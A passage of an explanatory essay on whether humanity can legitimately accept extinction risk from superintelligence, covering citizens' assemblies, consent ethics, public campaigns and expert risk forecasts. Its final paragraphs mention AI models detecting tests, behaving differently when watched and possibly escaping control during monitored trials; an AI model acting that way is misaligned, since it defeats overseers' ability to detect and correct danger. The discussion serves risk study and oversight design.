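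None of the four clearly gives citizens a binding vote on how much risk to accept. The global assembly comes closest to addressing that question, and the American council comes closest to having binding power.

### Speed, briefings and parliaments

New frontier models can appear only weeks apart, while Frazier's council would need three months for its briefing alone. An assembly that had to approve every model would either delay releases or fall far behind them.

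The best reply is that citizens should set limits in advance rather than judge each release. For routine decisions, the 1996 committee similarly recommended that people deliberate once about a general procedure, which officials could then apply many times. An assembly might spend six months deciding what chance of catastrophe is tolerable and what should happen if a developer cannot show that its model is below that. Regulators could then apply those decisions in days. They could also apply them in emergencies, when there is no time to convene anybody. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* adds that standing panels can reconvene quickly, and that several could work in parallel on safety, economic change and other subjects.

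In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes a process with three stages that run at different speeds. AI systems would first consult huge numbers of people through existing chatbots and produce a draft within months. Participants would then discuss it online together. Local and national assemblies would follow, and a final global assembly could ratify, change or replace the draft. The result would have no legal force, but governments and campaigners could invoke it as they do the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

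The first stage is feasible. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. But this stage would leave out people who do not use chatbots, though they face the same risk, and would depend on the companies whose conduct is at issue. Landemore also cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 leading models with a survey of 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. She would use several models and let the later, human stages correct the draft. This is sensible only if those stages happen, because otherwise the uncorrected draft would become the final version.

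Briefing the citizens is a harder problem. The 1996 committee noted that a "risk ladder", a chart that ranks dangers by annual deaths, can give a different impression of the same risk depending on which dangers are at the top and bottom. An annual risk of 4 in 100,000 looks small next to the risk from solo climbing and large next to the risk from lightning. Under Frazier's plan, experts in government and industry would compile the training materials, so companies would help teach the people who choose the rules for their products.

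Organisers can publish the briefing, let critics of the industry write part of it and allow members to call other witnesses. Ministers and chief executives rely on briefings too, and outsiders rarely see those. A stricter test would be to give two assemblies separate briefings, one from AI developers and one from their critics. If both reached the same conclusion, the briefing probably did not determine it. A loaded question is harder to guard against. An assembly asked on what conditions companies may build superintelligence cannot say that they should not build it, much as the studies of Yucca Mountain took the need for a repository for granted. Members should therefore be able to change the question.

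The last objection is that a parliament already has a mandate and voters can remove its members, but they cannot vote out a citizens' assembly that makes a mistake. Frazier replies that Americans think so poorly of Congress that many would reject its choice automatically. This reply is weak, because distrust of Congress does not create trust in 100 strangers, and the losing side could dismiss an assembly's choice just as quickly.

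Someone who votes for a party because of its tax policy has not said anything about the risk of extinction. The danger also extends beyond the borders of any one parliament's mandate. Even governments acting together may have different priorities from other people. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that in more than 1,500 written submissions to the UN Dialogue, governments were the only group to put building up their AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Those who sent submissions are not a random sample of the public, but the difference is a reason to ask such a sample.

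An assembly also doesn't have to compete with parliament. Legislators could commission it, promise in advance to vote on its proposals by a fixed date, and keep the final decision. Voters could then punish them for a bad decision. The promise matters because online participation can attract plenty of activity without giving anyone real influence unless institutions commit to it, as *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, warns.

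*The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* questions why advocates of democratic control of AI have settled on deliberation and lotteries. It favours an approach based on "contentious publics", which gives more room to political conflict. A union or protest movement can keep up pressure for years, whereas an assembly disbands once its members have voted. An advisory assembly may need such allies, because a government that dislikes its report can wait for people to forget it.

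## The view that nobody may be put at grave risk without consent

Some people hold that nobody may put others at grave risk without their consent. On this view, even a fair vote cannot justify the risk, just as a patient's relatives cannot vote to make him have an operation. If a citizens' assembly voted 90 to 10 to let developers build superintelligence, the ten who voted against it would face the same danger as the ninety, and so would the billions of people who had no seat in the assembly.

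Medicine applies a strict version of this rule. A patient can refuse an operation for a bad reason, or for none, even if the surgeon is sure it would add ten years to the patient's life. In research, the requirement gained prominence in reaction to abuses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, called the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The committees that review medical research usually weigh the risks against the benefits and make sure that participants give informed consent, as Ross and Athanassoulis describe in *The Role of Research Ethics Committees in Making Decisions About Risk*. A study that doesn't seek consent fails review even if its likely benefits far outweigh its risks.

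Consent can also change what kind of act something is. MacLean (2012), in *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values*, points out that consent distinguishes life-saving surgery from assault with a deadly weapon. Suppose a company secretly gave a million sleeping strangers a drug that killed 1% of them and added five years to the lives of the rest. If they had 40 years left on average, each would lose 0.4 years in expectation and gain almost five. Hardly anyone would excuse the company on those grounds. A developer that expects a 1% chance of extinction and long lives otherwise exposes each person to similar odds, also without their consent.

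A serious reply to this view is that people who are already dying were never asked to consent to a halt, and they may die because of it if AI would have cured them. Defenders of consent can answer that a dying patient may take an experimental drug himself but may not make the whole ward take it. This answer relies on a moral difference between imposing a danger and failing to rescue someone. Bostrom and Jones leave that difference out of their calculations, which count a lost year of life the same whatever caused the loss.

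### What valid consent requires

Consent is normally valid only if people have the relevant information, understand it and are free to refuse. Research subjects are usually free to withdraw later as well.

The philosopher Eric Chwang argues that how much a doctor must disclose depends on what the patient needs to know to decide. For AI, that would probably include the range of credible risk estimates, who stands to gain, and whether safer methods could bring similar benefits. People can consent even when the size of a risk is disputed. They join trials of new drugs whose dangers nobody knows, and they can agree to an unknown danger if the researchers admit that it is unknown. The bigger problem is that few of the people exposed to AI risk have received this information. Jacob Coxon's resignation post had 150 million views, but even if each came from a different person, it reached less than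 2% of humanity.

Telling people about a risk is easier than making sure they understand it. A doctor can ask a patient to explain the risks back in his own words, but nobody can do that with eight billion people. Researchers and the public took Evan Hubinger's 10% figure to mean different things, which shows how easily a number can mislead when it is given without explanation. An assembly can give a hundred people a working week of briefing and discussion, but this doesn't help everyone else understand the risk.

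The comparison with medicine fails because individuals cannot opt out of the risk from superintelligence. A patient can refuse an operation, and even people who live near a dam can sell their houses and leave. Somebody who rejects superintelligence, stops using AI and moves to a remote island still faces much the same risk of extinction.

Humanity could withdraw from AI development as long as governments can stop training runs and shut down data centres. It might lose that option if a model escaped human control or thousands of people downloaded a dangerous one. In this respect, agreeing to superintelligence would be more like agreeing to an amputation, which cannot be undone, than like joining a drug trial, which participants can leave.

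Companies could do much more to inform people. But they cannot give each person an effective right to refuse, because refusing protects a person only if everyone stops developing AI.

### Nozick and Thomson on imposed risk

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes a person's rights as a boundary that others may cross with that person's consent. If the person has not consented, a society can forbid the crossing or allow it on condition that whoever crosses pays compensation. Nozick counts compensation as full only if it leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened.

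He gives several reasons for not letting people simply cross and pay. Some injuries are beyond compensation, and extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Another reason is that the threat of injury causes fear. A man who hears that somebody received $2,000 for a broken arm may think the victim lucky. But if a stranger told him, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do", the man would spend the month afraid, and he would get nothing for that fear if the stranger attacked someone else instead.

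Nozick's remaining reason is that people tend to get less when they are compensated afterwards than when they can negotiate beforehand. Suppose a factory would pay up to $1,000 for permission to do something to a neighbour, who would accept $100. If they negotiated, they would settle somewhere between the two. If the factory may act first and pay full compensation afterwards, it pays only $100 and keeps the rest of the gain. This reason applies to AI even if the technology turns out well, because developers have so far imposed the risk without negotiating. The people exposed might have demanded a share of the profits, guaranteed access to new medicines, or a slower pace.

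Nozick also asked, conversely, why a society should ever allow boundary crossings without prior consent. Risk makes this question difficult because nearly everything people do carries some chance of hurting someone. He doubted that a theory of rights could pick a probability below which a risk stops mattering. A tradition in which stealing even a penny violates someone's rights has no minimum size of harm, so it has no obvious minimum probability of harm either.

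In one version of Judith Jarvis Thomson's Russian roulette case, A spins the cylinder of a revolver and pulls the trigger on B, who is asleep. The chamber is empty and B never finds out. B is unharmed, but A has surely wronged him. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, adds that a bystander could rightly have used force to stop A, and that the state could punish A afterwards. If so, a developer that gambled with human extinction would have acted wrongly even if extinction did not happen. Thomson also imagined turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She thought that she ought not to have caused the death, but that turning on the stove was permissible.

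Smith describes two problems with using a fixed limit on probability to separate the revolver from the stove. Suppose people may impose any risk below 1 in 500,000. A could then collect 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, load one chamber of one of them, pick a revolver at random and fire it at B. B's chance of dying would be 1 in 600,000, which is within the limit, but A's conduct would still be outrageous.

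The limit can also reward a polluter for endangering more people. If he dumps a chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, which is over the limit. If he dumps it in a river with a million people downstream, each has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, which is allowed, even though the chance that he harms at least one of them is about 63%.

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, argues that every imposed risk infringes a right, however small the risk. To avoid forbidding ordinary life, he borrows Thomson's idea that infringing a right is sometimes permissible. Someone who will die without a drug may take a little from an absent neighbour's large supply, although this infringes the neighbour's rights and creates a duty to compensate her. The heavier the burden on the person whose right is infringed, the more good it takes to justify the infringement.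 The pleasure of a Sunday drive can justify a one-in-a-million risk to somebody who lives beside the road. In normal circumstances, no amount of good would justify exposing a person to high levels of radiation.

Smith objects that this makes rights too easy to override, because a wish for toast would outweigh them whenever someone used a toaster. He instead distinguishes how probable a harm is from how normal it would be. If a toaster burns down the house next door, something has gone wrong that needs explaining, but a revolver that fires during Russian roulette has worked as usual. If Anthropic built superintelligence without the alignment plan that Hubinger said it lacked, a loss of control would look more like the revolver firing than the toaster starting a fire.

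These puzzles matter most for tiny risks. Imposing a chance of extinction above 10% is like firing a revolver at someone with one bullet in fewer than ten chambers, and all of these philosophers would want a very good justification for that. If the true chance is one in a billion, building AI is closer to an everyday risk such as making toast. McCarthy's sliding scale could still permit a risk between these two if the benefits were great enough, so a right against risk does not by itself forbid advanced AI.

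### The veto problem

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) explains why the simplest way to respect consent, giving every exposed person a veto, would not work. Anyone could forbid a neighbour to drive, because cars kill pedestrians, and the neighbour could forbid them to heat their house with coal, because the smoke damages his health. People would block each other until they had created "a society of stalemates". If only one person in a million worldwide refused, there would still be about 8,200 vetoes against AI. And if delaying a cure also counts as imposing a risk, a single cancer patient could veto a halt to AI.

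Public bodies have long had this problem, because a safety agency makes one decision for a whole country. In *Risk and Consent*, MacLean (1982) thought consent was the most promising way to justify such decisions, and doubted that appeals to justice, rights or efficiency would do much to justify them. But he accepted that agencies cannot obtain actual consent from large numbers of people, so he turned to indirect kinds of consent, including what a reasonable person would agree to. Of the three models he described, those that could justify more decisions were also more controversial.

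In a later chapter, *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis* (MacLean, 1986), MacLean noted that legislation created most of these agencies, but not to let them do whatever they pleased. He asked how they could appeal to the consent of the governed. AI companies are in a weaker position than these agencies, since no legislature set up the companies to decide how much danger the public should bear.

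Another response is to limit the right itself. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) proposes that everybody has a right not to face serious risks from others without sufficient reasons, but also a right, within limits, to do things that endanger others. He separates risks that people must be free to impose, because a general ban would severely restrict their freedom, from risks that would do too much damage to others' well-being if everyone could impose them. This helps to explain why a veto over driving seems absurd and a veto over superintelligence does not. Banning cars would restrict almost everybody's daily life, whereas banning superintelligence would directly restrict a few companies, though it could also deprive many people of its benefits.

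### A fair system of risk-taking

Hansson maintains that people have a right not to be exposed to risk and asks what could override it. He starts with the usual rule of risk analysis and revises it four times.

| A person may be exposed to a risk only if … | Problem |
|---|---|
| 1. a greater benefit outweighs it | One person can bear the danger while another gets the benefit |
| 2. a greater benefit to her outweighs it | It would stop road traffic and almost all technology |
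| 3. rule 2 holds, or she shares the risk with others in a system that benefits her | It allows driving, but people cannot exchange one kind of risk for another |
| 4. it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | One class can leave the dangerous work to another that barely gains |
| 5. that system is also equitable | This is Hansson's own proposal |

The move from rule 3 to rule 4 allows for exchanges between strangers. A woman may live near a factory whose products she never uses, while a distant factory pollutes someone else's air to make something she does use. Neither person gains from the factory nearby, but both can gain from a society that has the two factories. Rule 5 requires each to receive a fair share of the advantages. Hansson calls the rule preliminary and says it must be specified further before anyone can apply it.

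In ordinary risk analysis, it is enough to show that a risk is acceptable in total, but Hansson would require reasons for exposing a particular person to it. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018), he sorts the people concerned into those exposed to the risk, those who benefit and those who decide, and then looks for troubling combinations of these roles. The head of a frontier AI developer has all three roles, while a farmer who has never used AI and has no say in its development is exposed to the risk and may benefit little or not at all.

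Today's AI systems could probably meet Hansson's condition with better regulation. Their ordinary risks, such as bad advice and online fraud, resemble the risks people already exchange with one another, and hundreds of millions of people find the systems useful.

The requirement that the system work to each person's advantage is harder for superintelligence to meet. Bostrom's limits are mostly averages, but under Hansson's rule the limit depends on the person with the most to lose. Suppose again that success would add 20 years to everyone's life. A newborn with 80 years ahead of her gains only if the chance of extinction is below 1 − 80/100, or 20%. At exactly 20% she gains nothing, while the 80-year-old in the earlier example goes from 8 expected years to 22.4. A risk just below 20% would satisfy rule 4, because even the newborn would gain slightly, but it would almost certainly fail rule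 5, because nearly all the advantage would go to older people. Anybody who would never receive the treatment should refuse any risk, unless AI benefited them in some other way.

A developer could reply that AI is part of modern technology as a whole, which has helped almost everyone, including people who never chose it. Suppose modern technology has given a woman 30 extra years of life and she has 40 left. A 10% chance of extinction would take away 4 of those years on average, so she would still be 26 years better off overall. Hansson's wording does not clearly rule this argument out. This is a weakness, because almost any new risk could then be justified by adding it to a sufficiently beneficial system. The natural fix is to ask whether she would be better off with the new risk than with the same system without it. Vaccines and electricity do not depend on superintelligence, so their benefits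 would not count towards justifying its risk.

Exchanges of risk also work best when there are many of them, because a person who loses from one factory may gain from the next, and bad luck tends to even out across a society. Hansson observes that nothing can even out a nuclear war or a major ecological threat to human life. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to receive the benefits they were owed.

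Developing superintelligence does not currently meet Hansson's condition, mainly because no institution guarantees the people exposed to the risk a fair share of the possible benefits. If a treaty guaranteed that share and the risk were much lower, development might meet the condition without unanimous consent.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) reach a related conclusion through international law. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, they argue that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI's extinction risk. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing protection against serious or irreversible harm, though they acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact contours. The duty they describe would protect people without requiring their consent, so a government could meet it and still impose a risk that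 its citizens had refused.

### Consent as a political demand

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy ...". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists early supporters who agree on little else, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. Tens of thousands of people have since signed.

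The institute's Anthony Aguirre complained that nobody building these systems had been "asking humanity if this is OK". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, described the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. His description fits the statement's scientific condition but omits its public one, under which superintelligence that every expert considered safe would remain illegal if the public did not want it.

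*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeated both conditions in March. According to the Future of Life Institute, a coalition wrote the declaration in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. By early December 2026 it had 908 named signatories and the support of 313 organisations. The signatories included Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business.

The declaration calls for public agreement to much more than the risk of extinction. One of its 33 principles says that decisions about how AI transforms work, society and civic life need democratic support, and that neither companies nor governments should make them by decree. This goes well beyond a right against grave risk, since a person can lose a job without facing danger to their life. The technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, supported the declaration's spirit but added demands, including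 a say for workers in when and how companies develop AI.

### What would count as buy-in

Neither text defines "strong public buy-in". The closest thing to a measure is a survey of 2,000 American adults in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). It counted 57% of them as not "bought in" to expert-level AI under current conditions, made up of the 17% who never wanted it and the 40% who wanted at least a halt until it was proven safe and controllable. This can show that buy-in is lacking, but not how much support would be enough, or whether Americans' support could count as everyone else's.

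The requirements for valid consent suggest a more demanding test. People would need to know what they were agreeing to, which connects the statement's two conditions, because scientists would have to reach a consensus on safety before the public could rely on it. Refusal would also need to have an effect, and the statement provides for this by keeping development illegal by default, whether people say no or are never asked.

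People could gradually lose the freedom to refuse even if they kept a formal vote. If they came to depend on AI for their jobs and medical care, many might support the next system because they could no longer risk opposing it, much as a tenant accepts a rent increase when there is nowhere else to live. This is a reason to ask for consent early, though people would then know less about the technology.

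The statement also specifies when a prohibition may end, but not whether the public could reinstate it. A research subject can withdraw consent during a trial. The public might be able to do something similar if governments permitted development in stages and asked for consent again before each one, while people could still stop it.

Even then, buy-in would fall short of the consent a surgeon needs. With 80% support worldwide, about 1.6 billion people would still face a risk they had not agreed to. Hansson's rule would entitle them to a fair share of the gains and to reasons for exposing them in particular, but not to a veto.

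## Can the remaining risk be estimated well enough to accept or refuse it?

Some of the five views depend more than others on a numerical estimate of the risk. A regulator who enforces a limit has to know roughly whether a model exceeds it. Jones's calculation gives the highest risk worth taking, so somebody must still estimate the actual risk. Consent and deliberation can work without an agreed figure, but people still need to hear what experts believe, how they reached those beliefs, and what nobody knows.

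### Forecasts and how researchers obtained them

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's latest answers on catastrophe, given between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The institute defined a global catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start. It asked how likely AI was to cause one under different assumptions about progress up to 2030. With slow progress, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

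The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. By 2100, the estimates rise to 2% and 10%. Panellists of all outlooks agreed that faster progress adds risk because it leaves governments less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow that large, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

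On these forecasts, whether the risk is tolerable depends largely on how fast AI improves. A 2.4% chance by 2050 would put the yearly risk at Britain's upper limit for a member of the public, and the forecasts are 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. If those were the only two possibilities, the combined risk would pass the limit once the chance of rapid progress exceeded 35%.

The panel thought a smaller disaster was much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters said 70%, and the public only 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

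*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures for a wider range of harms. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. A harm counted as a catastrophe if, for example, it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy.

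The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies add no new safeguards. For dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, the average estimate was 21.5%. With practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says that most risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years "intolerable". That is a fair judgement about a million deaths, but a severe hurricane can do $100 billion of damage, and people are still allowed to live on the coast. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms in their top category may not be equally bad, and that their figures summarise what experts believe rather than how often such events happen.

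The two panels' estimates are also hard to reconcile. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave at most a one-in-four chance by 2031 to any AI-driven event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The Delphi experts gave nearly as high a chance to catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone. Part of the gap may come from intangible harms, which only the Delphi study counted. The Delphi study also reported averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the institute reported medians.

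The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the latest round took place in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, about 10% responded, and 1,580 people remained in the analysis. People already worried about AI may have been more likely to respond.

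The wording of a question can also change the answers a lot. The same researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but didn't expect every occupation to be automated until 2098, although these sound like almost the same event. Answers about extinction are probably at least as sensitive to wording.

| Forecast | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2050 | 1% (slow progress), 5% (rapid) |
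| Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts, 2026 | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts, 2025 | Catastrophe in the wide sense from dangerous capabilities within five years | 21.5% (average) |
| AI Impacts, AI authors, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe loss of human power, no date | 10% |
| Forecasting tournament, AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
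| Forecasting tournament, superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

People who have worked at AI companies have given individual estimates too, and some are much higher. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, and calls that absurdly high. The nonprofit that interviewed them admits it did not choose a representative sample. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* quotes Amodei's figure of 25%, but that is the chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

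### The case against using the numbers

In September 2026 the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see that admission as a good reason for governments to ignore the percentage. They made the argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) and republished it in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2026 because they thought the new estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones.

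Narayanan and Kapoor start from how people normally justify a probability. One way is to count past cases, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers. Nobody can do this for extinction by AI, because past animal extinctions and industrial revolutions are no guide to whether people would lose control of a superintelligent machine. Another way is to calculate the risk from a trusted theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out how often large ones should happen. AI has no such theory. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that the forecasters "aren't drawing on any special knowledge".

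Their main evidence is the 2022 tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another and could earn money for succeeding. Few changed their minds. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

A good track record does not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. If an event happens after a forecaster called it impossible, the same rule gives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report a high probability. People who think AI could transform the world are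 also more likely to go into AI research.

Finally, they argue that a government can legitimately restrict people's freedom only if it gives them reasons that everyone can be expected to accept, and a hunch is not such a reason. A ban on releasing open models, for example, would impose real losses on the people who use them.

Other critics doubt that AI researchers are the right experts to ask. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objects that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from. Someone who builds language models may know no more than a layperson about how hard it is to spread a virus.

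Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Their argument is strong against estimates of extinction, and fairly strong against estimates of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, since neither has a close precedent in technology. It is much weaker against the 62% figure. Infrastructure failures and cyberattacks happen often enough to study, and within the next few years it will be clear whether the panel was roughly right about their frequency.

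Researchers who do not think in probabilities also seem less worried about extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). Only 3% named existential risk, and 4% named alignment and control. O'Donovan and colleagues think surveys like AI Impacts' treat researchers as if they could see the future, and hide how uncertain the researchers are.

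This is consistent with the 10% median, because a researcher can take extinction seriously and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. Only 7.6% of the invited researchers responded. They answered in the summer of 2024, and opinion may have changed since then. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

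The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that ignorance of the risk supports neither side. In a 2024 essay, they wrote that restricting AI development was unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander pointed out in a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, that this is also a confident claim about a risk nobody can estimate.

Doubt about a high estimate does not make the risk negligible. Suppose a minister thinks the true chance of extinction is equally likely to be 10% or one in a million. The average is about 5%. To bring it below 0.1%, the minister would have to be more than 99% sure that the low figure was right, and sceptics themselves argue that nobody can be that sure.

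### How plausible a danger has to be

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this principle when they admit many people with harmless chest pain to avoid sending home someone who is having a heart attack. Price does not try to settle how likely extinction is, but he thinks that people who want to set the risk aside have a heavier burden of proof than people who want to examine it.

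His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The day before the launch in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers thought it was about 1 in 100. The managers didn't need to know which figure was right to see they should wait for warmer weather. But delaying a launch by a few days is a much smaller loss than halting AI for a long time, so the comparison supports an investigation better than a ban.

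Physics has closer precedents, because the whole world was at stake. Before the first atomic test, Trinity, in 1945, scientists considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* reports that their calculations showed fairly definitively that it could not. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly thought that a chance of about 3 in a million would have been at the edge of acceptable during a world war. With about 2.3 billion people alive, that meant about 7,000 expected deaths. A 1% chance of extinction is more than 3,000 times Compton's figure.

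At Trinity, scientists took an unlikely disaster seriously, but the project was secret and the public had no say. Particle colliders are a better precedent for public scrutiny. When Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York prepared to open a new collider, some people feared it would create small black holes or a kind of matter that could destroy the Earth. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) describes a flurry of articles in the popular press. Physicists reviewed the danger and published their reasons for thinking it extremely small. In a revised version of their review, they accepted that some of their limits on the risk could fail if certain pessimistic assumptions were true.

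The physicists had good theories and evidence from nature, since cosmic rays have been causing violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon. AI researchers have nothing comparable, so a public review of AI would be at least as justified as the one at Brookhaven but much less likely to end in agreement.

If a tiny chance of a huge disaster is enough, as in Price's principle, anyone could block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Price replies that this does not matter for AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny, but that reply relies on estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. A safer version would say that a danger deserves investigation when many knowledgeable people take it seriously and nobody has shown that they are wrong. This standard would cover AI but no longer colliders.

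Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this version. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they describe warnings about extinction as sincere but wrong, but still think governments spend far too little on protecting people from dangers that AI makes worse. They differ from Price's allies mainly over whether an unproven danger can justify restricting AI development.

### Accepting a risk without an agreed number

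A commenter on Gary Marcus's Substack suggests that people first settle how high a risk would have to be to change what they do, and only then look at the estimates. A range will often be enough to decide. The table applies some of the rules from earlier sections to the range from 0.25% to 12%, which covers the middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament.

| Rule | Highest chance of extinction it allows | At 0.25% | At 12% |
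|---|---|---|---|
| British upper limit for individual risk, from 2026 to 2100 | 0.74% | Tolerable, if ALARP | Refuse |
| Jones, growth only, risk aversion of 3 | 1.9% | Accept | Refuse |
| Jones, growth only, risk aversion of 2 | 4.9% | Accept | Refuse |
| Jones, growth and doubled life expectancy, risk aversion of 3 | 26.5% | Accept | Accept |
| Jones, growth only, risk aversion of about 1 | 35% | Accept | Accept |

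Under the last two rules, people who disagree about the odds would still agree to go ahead. The societal limit that extends the British criterion for industrial accidents would rule out the risk across the whole range of odds. A better forecast would therefore change the decision only under the first three rules. Arguments between supporters of the other rules are about values.

If the range of risk estimates includes the acceptable limit, the decision depends on whom the uncertainty counts against, and the evidence doesn't settle that. Narayanan and Kapoor count it against whoever wants to restrict AI, while British safety regulators count it against the operator.

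Some measures are worth taking at any risk estimate in the range. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely mainly on resilience, which they define as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm" (quoted in Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025). They cite a 2019 report which estimated that adequate pandemic preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. That is roughly $8 billion to $16 billion a year for the whole world, and the preparation would save lives even if AI never helped anyone make a virus. Their other recommendations include human oversight of AI systems and the use of AI to detect attacks, according to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026).

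Resilience helps only if people survive to recover. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit on AI risk, writes that all other resilience efforts are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects AI to start improving itself within about ten years and to outgrow the limits Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Preparing for pandemics and cyberattacks is worthwhile in any case, but it cannot settle whether to build superintelligence.

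Another approach is to take steps that people can reverse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model would cause a catastrophe if released everywhere at once. The developer first gives it to a small group for three months, with close monitoring and a way to withdraw it. If such a trial detects a dangerous model 80% of the time, the chance of releasing one widely by mistake falls from 10% to 2%. If it detects one only 10% of the time, the chance is still 9%.

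The value of a trial depends on whether dangerous models misbehave while being watched, and models are increasingly able to detect tests. But testers can at least study this problem by planting known faults and counting how many their monitoring catches. The trial must also be safe, so it cannot be used on a model that could escape.

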